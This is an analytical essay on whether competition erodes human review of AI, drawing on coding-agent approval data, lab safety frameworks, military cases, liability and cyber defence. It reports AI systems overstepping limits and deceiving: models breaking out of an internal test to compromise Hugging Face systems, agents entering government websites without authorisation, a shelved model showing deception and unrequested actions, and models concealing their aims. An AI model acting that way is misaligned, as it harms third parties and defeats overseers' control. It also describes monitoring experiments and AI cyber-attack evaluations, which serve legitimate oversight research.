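If human review delays a company's releases, its managers have a reason to cut that review. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. The total gain rose to 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with agents that work on their own. But these developers started only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, according to a summary by MIT Sloan.

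Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In economists' standard formula, if AI and human effort start with equal weight, unlimited AI work would raise output by only about 26 percent unless people also did more.

A company that bypassed the steps that people perform could therefore gain a lot. But review is only one of those steps. People also decide what to build and whether it is ready to sell, so a company that dropped review might still have to wait for those decisions.

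The extra releases may not be worth much either. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app stores, but no increase in total use. A company could still take customers from its rivals by releasing more, but the industry as a whole seems to have gained few customers.

### Users who let agents act without asking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a user's computer, including ones that delete files. Until August 2026, it normally asked for permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests and started a quarter of interactive sessions with the requests turned off.

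About half of the tool's command-line users had also written standing rules that let some commands run without their approval. This is a form of pre-authorisation, like the rules an Aegis crew writes for which contacts the ship should fire at, but many of the users' rules allowed almost any command.

A high approval rate may only mean that most requests are harmless. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and put one clearly dangerous command into each tester's session. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, in which software checks each command, stopped 937, or 89 percent. The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

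The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so using both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to only 89.6 percent.

Anthropic sells the tool and benefits from a result that justifies interrupting customers less. The testers also worked in a mock environment, and people probably take more care with their own files. Still, the gap is large enough to be good evidence against asking people to approve commands one at a time, though it's much weaker evidence against human review in general. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, so they evidently read at least some of the plans.

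People also give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop). The longest sessions without a stop nearly doubled in three months, to over 45 minutes. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' growing trust contributed as well as better AI.

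This can happen without competition, since hobbyist programmers also get tired of clicking "approve". Competition probably influences the companies that make the tools more than the people who use them. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team customers. It told them that business users of the mode produced about 25 percent more pull requests, though people who choose the mode may have been more productive already. OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, also offers automatic review. A toolmaker that required users to approve every command could easily lose customers to one that didn't.

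### What safety frameworks allow if a rival is careless

Companies that develop AI instead decide how much to test a model and what safeguards to add before they release it. Several have published frameworks that tie the safeguards to the model's capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a clause for the case where another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own, but only if:

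- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition would stop two companies with this clause from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards, but one careless company could still lead the rest to weaken theirs. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, OpenAI scored 80, and a rival released a model that scored 20. The condition would let OpenAI drop to 21, and every other company with the same clause could do the same.

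Whether OpenAI could relax its safeguards that far would depend on its judgement of the overall risk. If a terrorist can already get the same help from the rival's model, relaxing the safeguards on OpenAI's model adds little danger. That reasoning fails for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, because a second poorly controlled model is an additional danger whatever the first one does.

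Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause, and the company promised to press the US government for regulation if it used the clause. Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely in February 2025 that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and gave up an earlier promise to stop training models whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

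This is the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety rules, because the companies give competition as the reason. It is weaker evidence that they have lowered their safeguards, since a company can reserve the right to do so and never use it. The rules also keep changing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

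### Testing time

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, and the newspaper's sources blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

Both accounts could be true. Software can run thousands of known tests overnight, so fewer days don't always mean less testing. But a danger nobody has thought to test for may take weeks to appear.

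In 2026 OpenAI added tests and delayed training after a security incident. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that it then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August. In September it described a new alignment evaluation that can block a model before even OpenAI employees use it.

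These precautions slowed OpenAI down. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing OpenAI needs. If that applied to all of OpenAI's work, a rival with the same computers and no monitoring could do in ten months what took OpenAI twelve.

OpenAI also didn't wait for its closest competitor to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days before the August announcement that its safety measures were good enough and it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were expected to go public soon, which gave OpenAI another reason to worry about falling behind.

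### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Jain said that the model showed a high level of deception and did more than people had asked without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*).

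Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. This was its main selling point, but it was closely related to its main fault, unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had to weigh that behaviour against the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks, and chose not to release it. Competition therefore does not always force companies to accept less oversight in exchange for more capable AI.

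The decision is strong evidence against that claim, but it doesn't show that caution was expensive. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new model to sell, and it followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A start-up with a single product would have found the same decision much harder. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. Beaumont reports that the company had paused training its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

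The tests also had to find the problem before OpenAI could act on it. Competition might still lead a company to look less hard for faults, even if it never releases a model it knows to be faulty.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects to a private company making it. His objection bears on competition because another company with the same test results might have released the model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and says its own pauses hurt it competitively. That is plausible, though a company that has just slowed down also has an interest in rules that would slow its rivals.

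### What would have happened without competitors

Better AI can reduce human review even at a company with no rivals. Suppose a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each change, at a cost of $25, and finds a serious fault in one change out of 50. If each fault would have cost the company $2,000, a review saves $40 on average. The table shows whether review is still worth paying for if the AI makes half as many faults, or if the company loses $20 of business to rivals while each change waits for review.

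| | Losses prevented per review | Reviewer's time | Business lost while waiting | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals, current AI | $40 | $25 | $0 | Yes |
| No rivals, better AI | $20 | $25 | $0 | No |
| Rivals, current AI | $40 | $25 | $20 | No |

In the second row, the company drops review because the AI has improved, and customers may be no worse off than before. In the third row, the AI has not improved, and the company drops review only because waiting has become more expensive. Someone who knew only that both companies had stopped reviewing code couldn't tell the two cases apart.

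Competition can also make review more valuable. If every serious fault drove customers to a rival and so cost the company $5,000 instead of $2,000, an average review would prevent $100 of losses and would be worth its cost even in the third row.

The software company with the output target probably belongs somewhere between these cases. He and colleagues found that output changed by only about 10 percent at the date of the target. Most of the gain came as individual developers started using AI and then used it more. The target may have persuaded many of them to start, but the tools produced most of the extra code for reviewers to read. The company's own management set the target, and He and colleagues don't report whether a rival's progress prompted it.

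To measure how competition affects human review, researchers would have to compare organisations that use the same AI tools but face different levels of competition. For example, a government tax office and a bank might both use AI agents to maintain old software. If review fell equally in both, competition would be a poor explanation. The comparison would be imperfect, because budget cuts and ministers' demands for faster work can also reduce review at a tax office.

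There is stronger evidence that competition is to blame among AI developers than among their customers. Kaplan and the Financial Times's sources named competition as a cause. OpenAI's clause about rivals also makes sense only if competition is a factor, because better AI can't explain why a company would lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release.

### How commercial pressure differs from a missile attack

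Commercial time pressure is mostly self-imposed. The software company's managers chose twelve months when they could have chosen eighteen, and OpenAI planned an October release and then called it off, whereas a captain can't call off an incoming missile. The commercial cases therefore rarely involve an external deadline, which is one of the five conditions under which a military suffers for keeping human approval.

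A company that releases a product late also usually survives, though it loses sales. Suppose a product would earn $2 million a month, and the company permanently loses a tenth of its remaining customers to a rival for each month of delay. After a three-month delay, it would have lost $6 million in sales and about 27 percent of its customers, but it could still sell to the other 73 percent. A start-up is in more danger. If it has enough money for four months and its tests take six, it may close before it can sell anything.

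A competitor that launches earlier makes a late product less profitable but doesn't stop the late company from launching, whereas in the duel, ship A's faster computer leaves B's captain no time to fire. Firms that keep human review may also take decades to lose half the market, as in the earlier market-share example.

Companies best meet the condition that removing the person saves time. In the software company, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer than other changes to get from a person's first review to acceptance, even after He and colleagues adjusted for the size of the changes. A commander's ten-minute approval adds little to a three-day military operation, but code that an agent writes in ten minutes may wait a day for a reviewer. Managers who want to save that day could remove human review from only some changes, letting software approve a button's new colour while people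 still review changes to how the product stores passwords.

The remaining condition, that nobody can slow both sides, holds for navies in the middle of a battle but not for companies, because governments can require every competitor to run the same tests.

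## When keeping control is a competitive advantage

A company may want to keep testing its products even where no law requires it, because a faulty product can cost it more than a late one. Some writers apply this reasoning to armies. They accept that checks take time but argue that keeping control helps a side win, because commanders need forces that do what they intend, buyers adopt systems they trust, and mistakes harm the side that makes them.

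### What commanders gain from control

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that militaries have a reason to resist the pressure for speed because they want weapons they can trust and effective control over their own forces. He concedes that rigorous testing takes extra work in the near term, but he calls systems that do what people intend "a strength in the long run".

A commander who doesn't trust a drone swarm may leave it in storage, or keep friendly troops too far away for it to help them much. Suppose two armies each buy 1,000 drones. One tests them for three months, and its commanders then use 900. The other fields them immediately, but after the drones attack its own troops several times, its commanders use only 300. The second army has more drones in use for the first three months, but 600 fewer for the rest of the war.

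This argument supports being able to predict, correct and stop a weapon, which doesn't always require a person to approve each shot. A ship's crew can control its Phalanx gun fairly well by testing it, setting its limits and switching it off when it goes wrong.

Militaries also tolerate more accidents than the argument might suggest. Scharre reports that accidents killed more than 5,000 US service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the force. He adds that senior defence leaders have sometimes described safety and ethics as a burden that their adversaries don't carry. A military can therefore field unreliable weapons even when its commanders want reliable ones.

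### A rule for when review pays

An owner can work out whether a check is worthwhile by comparing the losses it prevents with the cost of waiting. Review pays when:

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > length of delay × cost of delay per hour

Suppose an AI system gets 2 percent of its decisions wrong, reviewers catch 60 percent of those errors, and each error costs $50,000. Review then saves an average of $600 per decision (0.02 × 0.60 × $50,000). If review takes two hours and each hour of waiting costs $100, the delay costs $200 and review is worth doing. If each hour costs $5,000, perhaps because a factory is idle, the delay costs $10,000 and the owner does better without review.

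A fuller calculation would include the reviewers' pay and the correct decisions they reject. If they rejected 1 percent of the correct decisions, and each was worth $10,000, those rejections would cost about $98 per decision.

The owner of the idle factory could still use a faster check. If it caught just as many errors, it would be worth the delay as long as it took less than about seven minutes. The owner could also review only the riskiest decisions. If a tenth of the decisions contained 80 percent of the errors, 16 percent of that group would be wrong, and reviewing each decision in it would be worth $4,800. Reviewing each of the other decisions would be worth only $133, less than the cost of a two-hour delay even at $100 an hour.

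In these examples the cost of waiting rises steadily, but when there is a response deadline, it jumps once the deadline passes. The crew of the ship described earlier has 12 seconds to decide whether to fire at a missile. Suppose the ship is worth $2 billion, a prompt shot would save it, and 2 percent of alarms come from friendly aircraft whose loss would do $500 million of harm. A check that catches 60 percent of those false alarms would then prevent an average of $6 million of harm per alarm.

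| Length of check | Cost to the idle factory | Cost to the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $14 | $0 |
| 13 seconds | $18 | $1.96 billion |
| 2 hours | $10,000 | $1.96 billion |

The ship's captain should therefore insist on a ten-second check but refuse a 13-second one. Waiting can suddenly become more harmful in business too, for example when a bid closes at noon, or when attackers are about to exploit a flaw that automated patching could fix. Most business decisions have no such cutoff, so a manager can usually accept a little more delay to gain a little more accuracy.

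### The tests that the V-22's managers skipped

Developers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft flew only 33 of 103 planned tests before a crash killed 19 people. *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter to the defence secretary from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains why. Flight tests began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule. To save money and catch up, managers cut the list to 49 tests, then dropped 16 of those, which involved heavily loaded aircraft at 0, 40 and 80 knots. The tests were partly meant to investigate vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift.

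In April 2000 a V-22 lost control in this way while descending in Arizona. Lewis reported for FlightGlobal that investigators blamed pilot error because the aircraft was descending much faster than the manual's limit of 800 feet a minute. But the Navy's test force found that the manual didn't adequately warn pilots about this danger, because the tests of fast descents were incomplete. The flight simulator didn't reproduce the loss of control either. Like the Patriot crews, the pilots were controlling a system they hadn't been given enough information to understand.

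Later tests found that pilots can escape vortex ring state by tilting the rotors forward about 15 degrees, according to SLDinfo's *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025), an article that defends the aircraft. Nobody can be sure that the 70 missing tests would have revealed this before the crash. But if the tests would have cost $50 million, and the crash cost $500 million in lives, equipment and delay, a better than one in ten chance of preventing it would have justified flying them.

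Skipping the tests doesn't seem to have brought the V-22 into service any sooner. According to *Osprey Aircraft*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Moldafsky, 2026), the defence secretary postponed the decision on full production in December 2000, and the Marine Corps didn't have the aircraft ready for operations until 2007. The April crash was only one cause of the delay. A second V-22 crashed in December 2000, and the Pentagon was also investigating how crews maintained the fleet.

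The managers' choice made more sense for them than for the Marine Corps. GAO found that across the Pentagon a failed test could make a programme look less attractive and expose it to budget cuts, so managers had a reason to put off difficult tests. Doing so spared them the immediate risk of a failure but left the people on board to face any undetected faults later. The case is good evidence that haste can hurt the side that hurries, but it can't show that a more careful competitor would have won, because no rival was racing to field a similar aircraft.

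### A mistake in close combat

Errors in a ground battle can directly harm the side that makes them. In August 2009, a platoon of US Army Rangers led by Ray Ramos was 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, and it fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight.

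In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) concludes that AI should inform decisions to kill but not make them. He thinks software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped him on the day of the shooting, but he doubts that software can judge intent in close combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use the context to work out which. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

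The 2009 shooting is better evidence for an independent check than for the claim that people judge better than machines. A person made the mistake, and everyone Ramos relied on was wrong in the same way. His point about clutter also fits the decision rule. If a weapon makes more errors in a crowded street than over open water, its owner has more to gain from review in the street, provided that the reviewer can see something the weapon missed and has time to act on it.

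### Whether buyers choose reliable AI

If customers reward control, a company that checks its models carefully should win business from one that doesn't. The evidence for this from 2025 and 2026 is thin. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says safety is central to Anthropic's brand. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). But those customers may have chosen Anthropic for how well its models write code rather than for safety, and the same article describes growing pressure to switch to cheaper models.

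In a 2026 survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI, the most common measures of success were higher productivity (55 percent) and lower costs (51 percent), according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. This suggests that buyers value control mostly for its effect on their own results. They may still care about reliability, because a tool that makes constant mistakes won't raise productivity for long.

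People also use AI that they don't trust. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 84 percent of respondents used AI tools or planned to, although more distrusted the tools' accuracy (46 percent) than trusted it (33 percent). A programmer can buy an unreliable tool and check its work, so a poor record may change how people use AI without stopping them from buying it.

Outside checks may help a company raise money. Abiri gives the example of a British financial regulator that lets companies test new products under its supervision. Firms that completed the tests reportedly attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but he also cites a study that found only a 15 percent increase in funding for participants. The larger figure probably reflects the kind of firm that completes the programme as well as the effect of the tests. Most of the firms were financial companies,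 so both results are weak evidence about AI developers.

Control can also save time inside a company. Abiri cites an IBM report that common standards for recording where data came from cut by 58 percent the time needed to clear outside data for use. IBM sells AI governance software, so it has an interest in this result, but the mechanism is plausible because staff with good records don't need to investigate each dataset from scratch.

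A buyer may object to a safeguard that leaves control with the seller. The Pentagon wanted reliable AI but still declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on limits to military use. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned potential investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. Anthropic also warned that its views on safety might provoke "political backlash", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies list many risks in a prospectus that never happen, so these warnings don't measure lost sales, but they show that a reputation for caution can repel some buyers as well as attract others.

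### How liability moves losses back to the developer

The decision rule gives a company too little reason to check its AI if other people pay for the mistakes. Suppose the developer bears only $5,000 of the $50,000 loss from each error, and someone who never bought the product bears the other $45,000. Review is still worth $600 in total, but only $60 to the developer. If the delay costs the developer $200, it will skip the review.

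Liability changes this by making the developer compensate its victims. The effect depends on how many of them succeed.

| Victims who recover their full loss | Developer's average loss per error | Value of review to the developer | Does a $200 delay pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $60 | No |
| One in five | $14,000 | $168 | No |
| One in three | $20,000 | $240 | Yes |
| All | $50,000 | $600 | Yes |

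Many victims can't afford a lawsuit or can't prove what caused the harm, so compensation alone may not be enough. In the second row, a government penalty that averaged about $2,700 per error would be enough to make review worth its cost.

US states have begun to seek such penalties. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states say ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide, among other harms. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. Texas has sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

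OpenAI replied that it has already built protections for children and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. The sums at stake could be large, given that Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over harm to children from social media (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A company that saw a one in ten chance of a bill that size would have reason to spend up to $1.8 billion to avoid it.

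California's suit deals most directly with human oversight. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate monitoring and putting growth before safety. The state says OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face reported it, and later admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. The state argues that outsiders shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments. It still has to prove its case in court.

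The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. It has demanded documents about their security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

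Lawsuits over false safety claims can lead companies either to improve their safeguards or to promise less, and promising less is cheaper. California is trying to penalise OpenAI's poor monitoring itself, not only what the company said about it. If it succeeds, companies would have less to gain from promising less.

Liability also works badly for the largest disasters. If a developer worth $100 billion runs a one in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million, or 1 percent of that harm. Insurance might not cover the rest. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry may lack "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

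### Errors that nobody notices or fixes

An owner can bear the full cost of its errors and still review too little because it doesn't notice them. If the managers in the first example noticed only one error in ten, they would estimate the error rate at 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent, conclude that review was worth $60, and drop a two-hour check that was saving them money.

This problem may get worse as AI improves. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also said that models have become better at concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

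Noticing a danger doesn't mean anyone will fix it. Moldafsky reported in February 2026 that 28 known safety risks specific to the V-22 aircraft were still unresolved, with a median age of about nine years. In 2023 and 2024, the Marine Corps and the Air Force had serious V-22 accidents at rates 36 to 88 percent above their earlier averages. The military owns the aircraft and loses its own people when one crashes, but it still let these risks linger. Officials blamed shifting funding priorities and poor communication for the delays. Not every accident came from one of these risks, and human error was the most common reported cause. Still, the record is hard to reconcile with the claim that owners reliably fix problems that harm them.

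### When the advantage comes too late

A careful company may be right that its rival is careless and still go bankrupt before the rival has an accident. Suppose its checks cost it $3 million a month in extra expenses and lost sales, and it has $60 million in reserve, enough for 20 months. Each month there is a 2 percent chance that the rival has an accident that sends customers to the careful company. The chance of such an accident within 20 months is only 33 percent (1 − 0.98²⁰). The company would need $105 million in reserve, enough for about 35 months, to have a slightly better than even chance of surviving.

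An accident might also frighten customers away from the whole industry, and the careful company would then suffer for its rival's mistake. Large companies can wait longer. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus in October. Even so, he takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic refuses to slow the most advanced AI development on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. If he is right, Anthropic expects control to help it compete only up to a point.

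### Control by the owner and oversight for the public

A system can obey its owner perfectly and still harm other people. A government that wants to put down protests may value an armed robot because it will fire when soldiers would refuse. If commanders want control, as Scharre argues, that government would want a very reliable weapon, but the reliability would not make the protesters any safer.

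The same difference exists inside companies, even ones with an unusual structure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance the interests of its shareholders with those of people affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the company's directors, while the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Under Delaware law, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests.

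Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus has little about risks to everyone else. That is partly because a prospectus is meant to inform investors, and this one does mention risks to humanity. But the gap he identifies is real, because investors who dislike how Anthropic controls its AI can sell their shares, while people whose hospital depends on a computer the AI might attack have no shares to sell and no vote. Unless a public regulator acts for them, they cannot stop a dangerous test before it begins.

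## Cyber defence as a case between the battlefield and the market

A hospital can decide how its own computers respond to an attack and whether they wait for a person before acting, though it can't stop an AI company from running a dangerous test. Its security staff, like a ship's crew, face an opponent who chooses when to attack. They also have to keep a service running, as a company's managers do, and a defence that shuts that service down by mistake can do as much damage as an intruder.

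### Where people approve the defence

Defenders usually work through five steps. They detect something suspicious, judge whether it is an attack, contain it by disconnecting affected machines from the network, patch the flaw that let the attacker in, and restore what the attacker damaged. The table gives illustrative times for a company where a person must approve each action.

| Step | Time for the work | Time waiting for approval |
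|---|---|---|
| Detect: software raises an alarm | 5 min | none |
| Judge: an analyst investigates | 30 min | none |
| Contain: isolate the machine | 1 min | 15 min |
| Patch: test the fix and install it everywhere | 72 h | 1 h |
| Restore: rebuild systems from backups | 2 weeks | 2 h |

Approval takes 15 of the 16 minutes of containment, but only about 1 percent of the time needed to patch. The company needs 51 minutes from the start of the suspicious activity to isolate a machine. If software judged the clear cases and isolated machines without waiting for approval, the company would need six minutes.

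Whether 51 minutes is too slow depends on the attacker. POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), written by the equipment maker Siemens Energy, warns that AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes while electricity companies take months to recover. But an intruder who breaks into one machine still has to move from it to something valuable, and defenders can use that time to cut the machine off. The months of recovery are mostly repair work, so removing approvals would hardly shorten them.

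### How soon attackers exploit a new flaw

How long a company can safely take to patch a flaw depends on how soon attackers use it after it becomes public. The Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, tracks this delay. For every listed flaw with a known exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in), it takes the earliest date any of its sources recorded an exploit and subtracts the date the US government's vulnerability database published the flaw.

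The delay seems to have fallen sharply. The median was 771 days in 2018 and 84 days in 2021, according to Resilient Cyber, which reports that the Clock used 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits. The median had dropped to about zero by 2023, according to StackHawk (2026), a company that sells security software. The Cipher Brief instead cites the mean, which it says fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The Clock's projected delay was one hour for later in 2026 and one minute by 2028.

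These figures probably exaggerate how much faster attackers have become. The Clock's published method counts demonstration code posted on GitHub as an exploit, though it notes that such code may not work in a real attack. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) quotes a different version of the site, which excluded demonstration code, and says that neither term is clearly defined. It also says that almost nobody was tracking exploited flaws in 2018, so some of the long delays from that year may be due to late record-keeping.

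Long delays also can't yet appear in the data for recent flaws. Suppose that every year attackers exploit half of the flaws after a week and the other half after two years. The average delay would be about a year for flaws from 2018 but only a week for flaws from 2026, because the slower half wouldn't have been exploited yet. The Clock would show a sharp fall in the average delay even though attackers were no faster, and its published method describes no correction for this.

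The forecasts are even weaker, because they extend a fitted curve. A curve through only the 2018 and 2021 medians would reach one minute in about 2037, nine years later than the Clock's forecast for the mean.

StackHawk also cites Google figures that are more useful for planning. Among flaws exploited after a patch came out, attackers exploited 12 percent within a day, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. A company that patched everything in a week would have been in time for 71 percent of these flaws, and one that patched in a day for 88 percent. Saving those six days makes a large difference, but skipping a one-hour approval would protect the company from only another half a percent if the first day's exploits were spread evenly over 24 hours.

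According to StackHawk, the Clock's mean is now below zero even without the most extreme cases, which means that, on average, exploits appear before the flaw is public. Late entries in the government database explain some of this. But when attackers do strike first, there is often no patch to approve, so even a company that installed every patch instantly would be too late.

### What AI attackers did to a network without defenders

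The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for its hardest network so far, which had strong protections and no planted way in. The task was to gain administrator control of the section that held the company's research.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
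|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 h | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 h | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had spent five months building the network.

The network ran automatic protection software but had no active defenders, human or AI, to respond to its alarms, as Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no real users.

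The result is strong evidence that AI can defeat good passive protection without human help, but much weaker evidence that human defenders are too slow. The median attack took 15.4 hours. If an early alarm had revealed it, the company in the earlier table, with its 51-minute response, could have isolated a machine long before the attack finished. The test can't show whether anyone would have noticed such an alarm among the others.

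The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none of the "Elite" ones.

The low cost may trouble defenders more than the speed. At $168 a run, an attacker could attempt a hundred such networks for $16,800, and a security firm that watches a hundred clients might have to investigate all of them on the same night. That is too much to review, but the firm can relieve the load with more analysts or better software. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

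### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70 percent of websites depend on the programming language PHP. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to develop working exploits and warned the foundation that maintains PHP.

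The foundation scheduled its fixes for 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the earliest known exploitation attempt to 17 October, four days earlier.

Many website owners closed their sites as a precaution. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports of sites that went into maintenance mode, and TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among those affected. Japanese banks also went offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

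The feared mass exploitation had not happened by 26 October, and there was no publicly confirmed victim, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, but only against decoy servers that he had deliberately made easy to exploit.

Reports of a few successful attacks emerged later. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, writes that one security company had seen at least six by 29 October. Another, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign that broke into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. The attacker had started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed it to 240. Most of the break-ins came two or three days after PHP released its fixes, so a company that took 73 hours to patch could have been too late, even if it had skipped the hour of approval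 and patched in 72.

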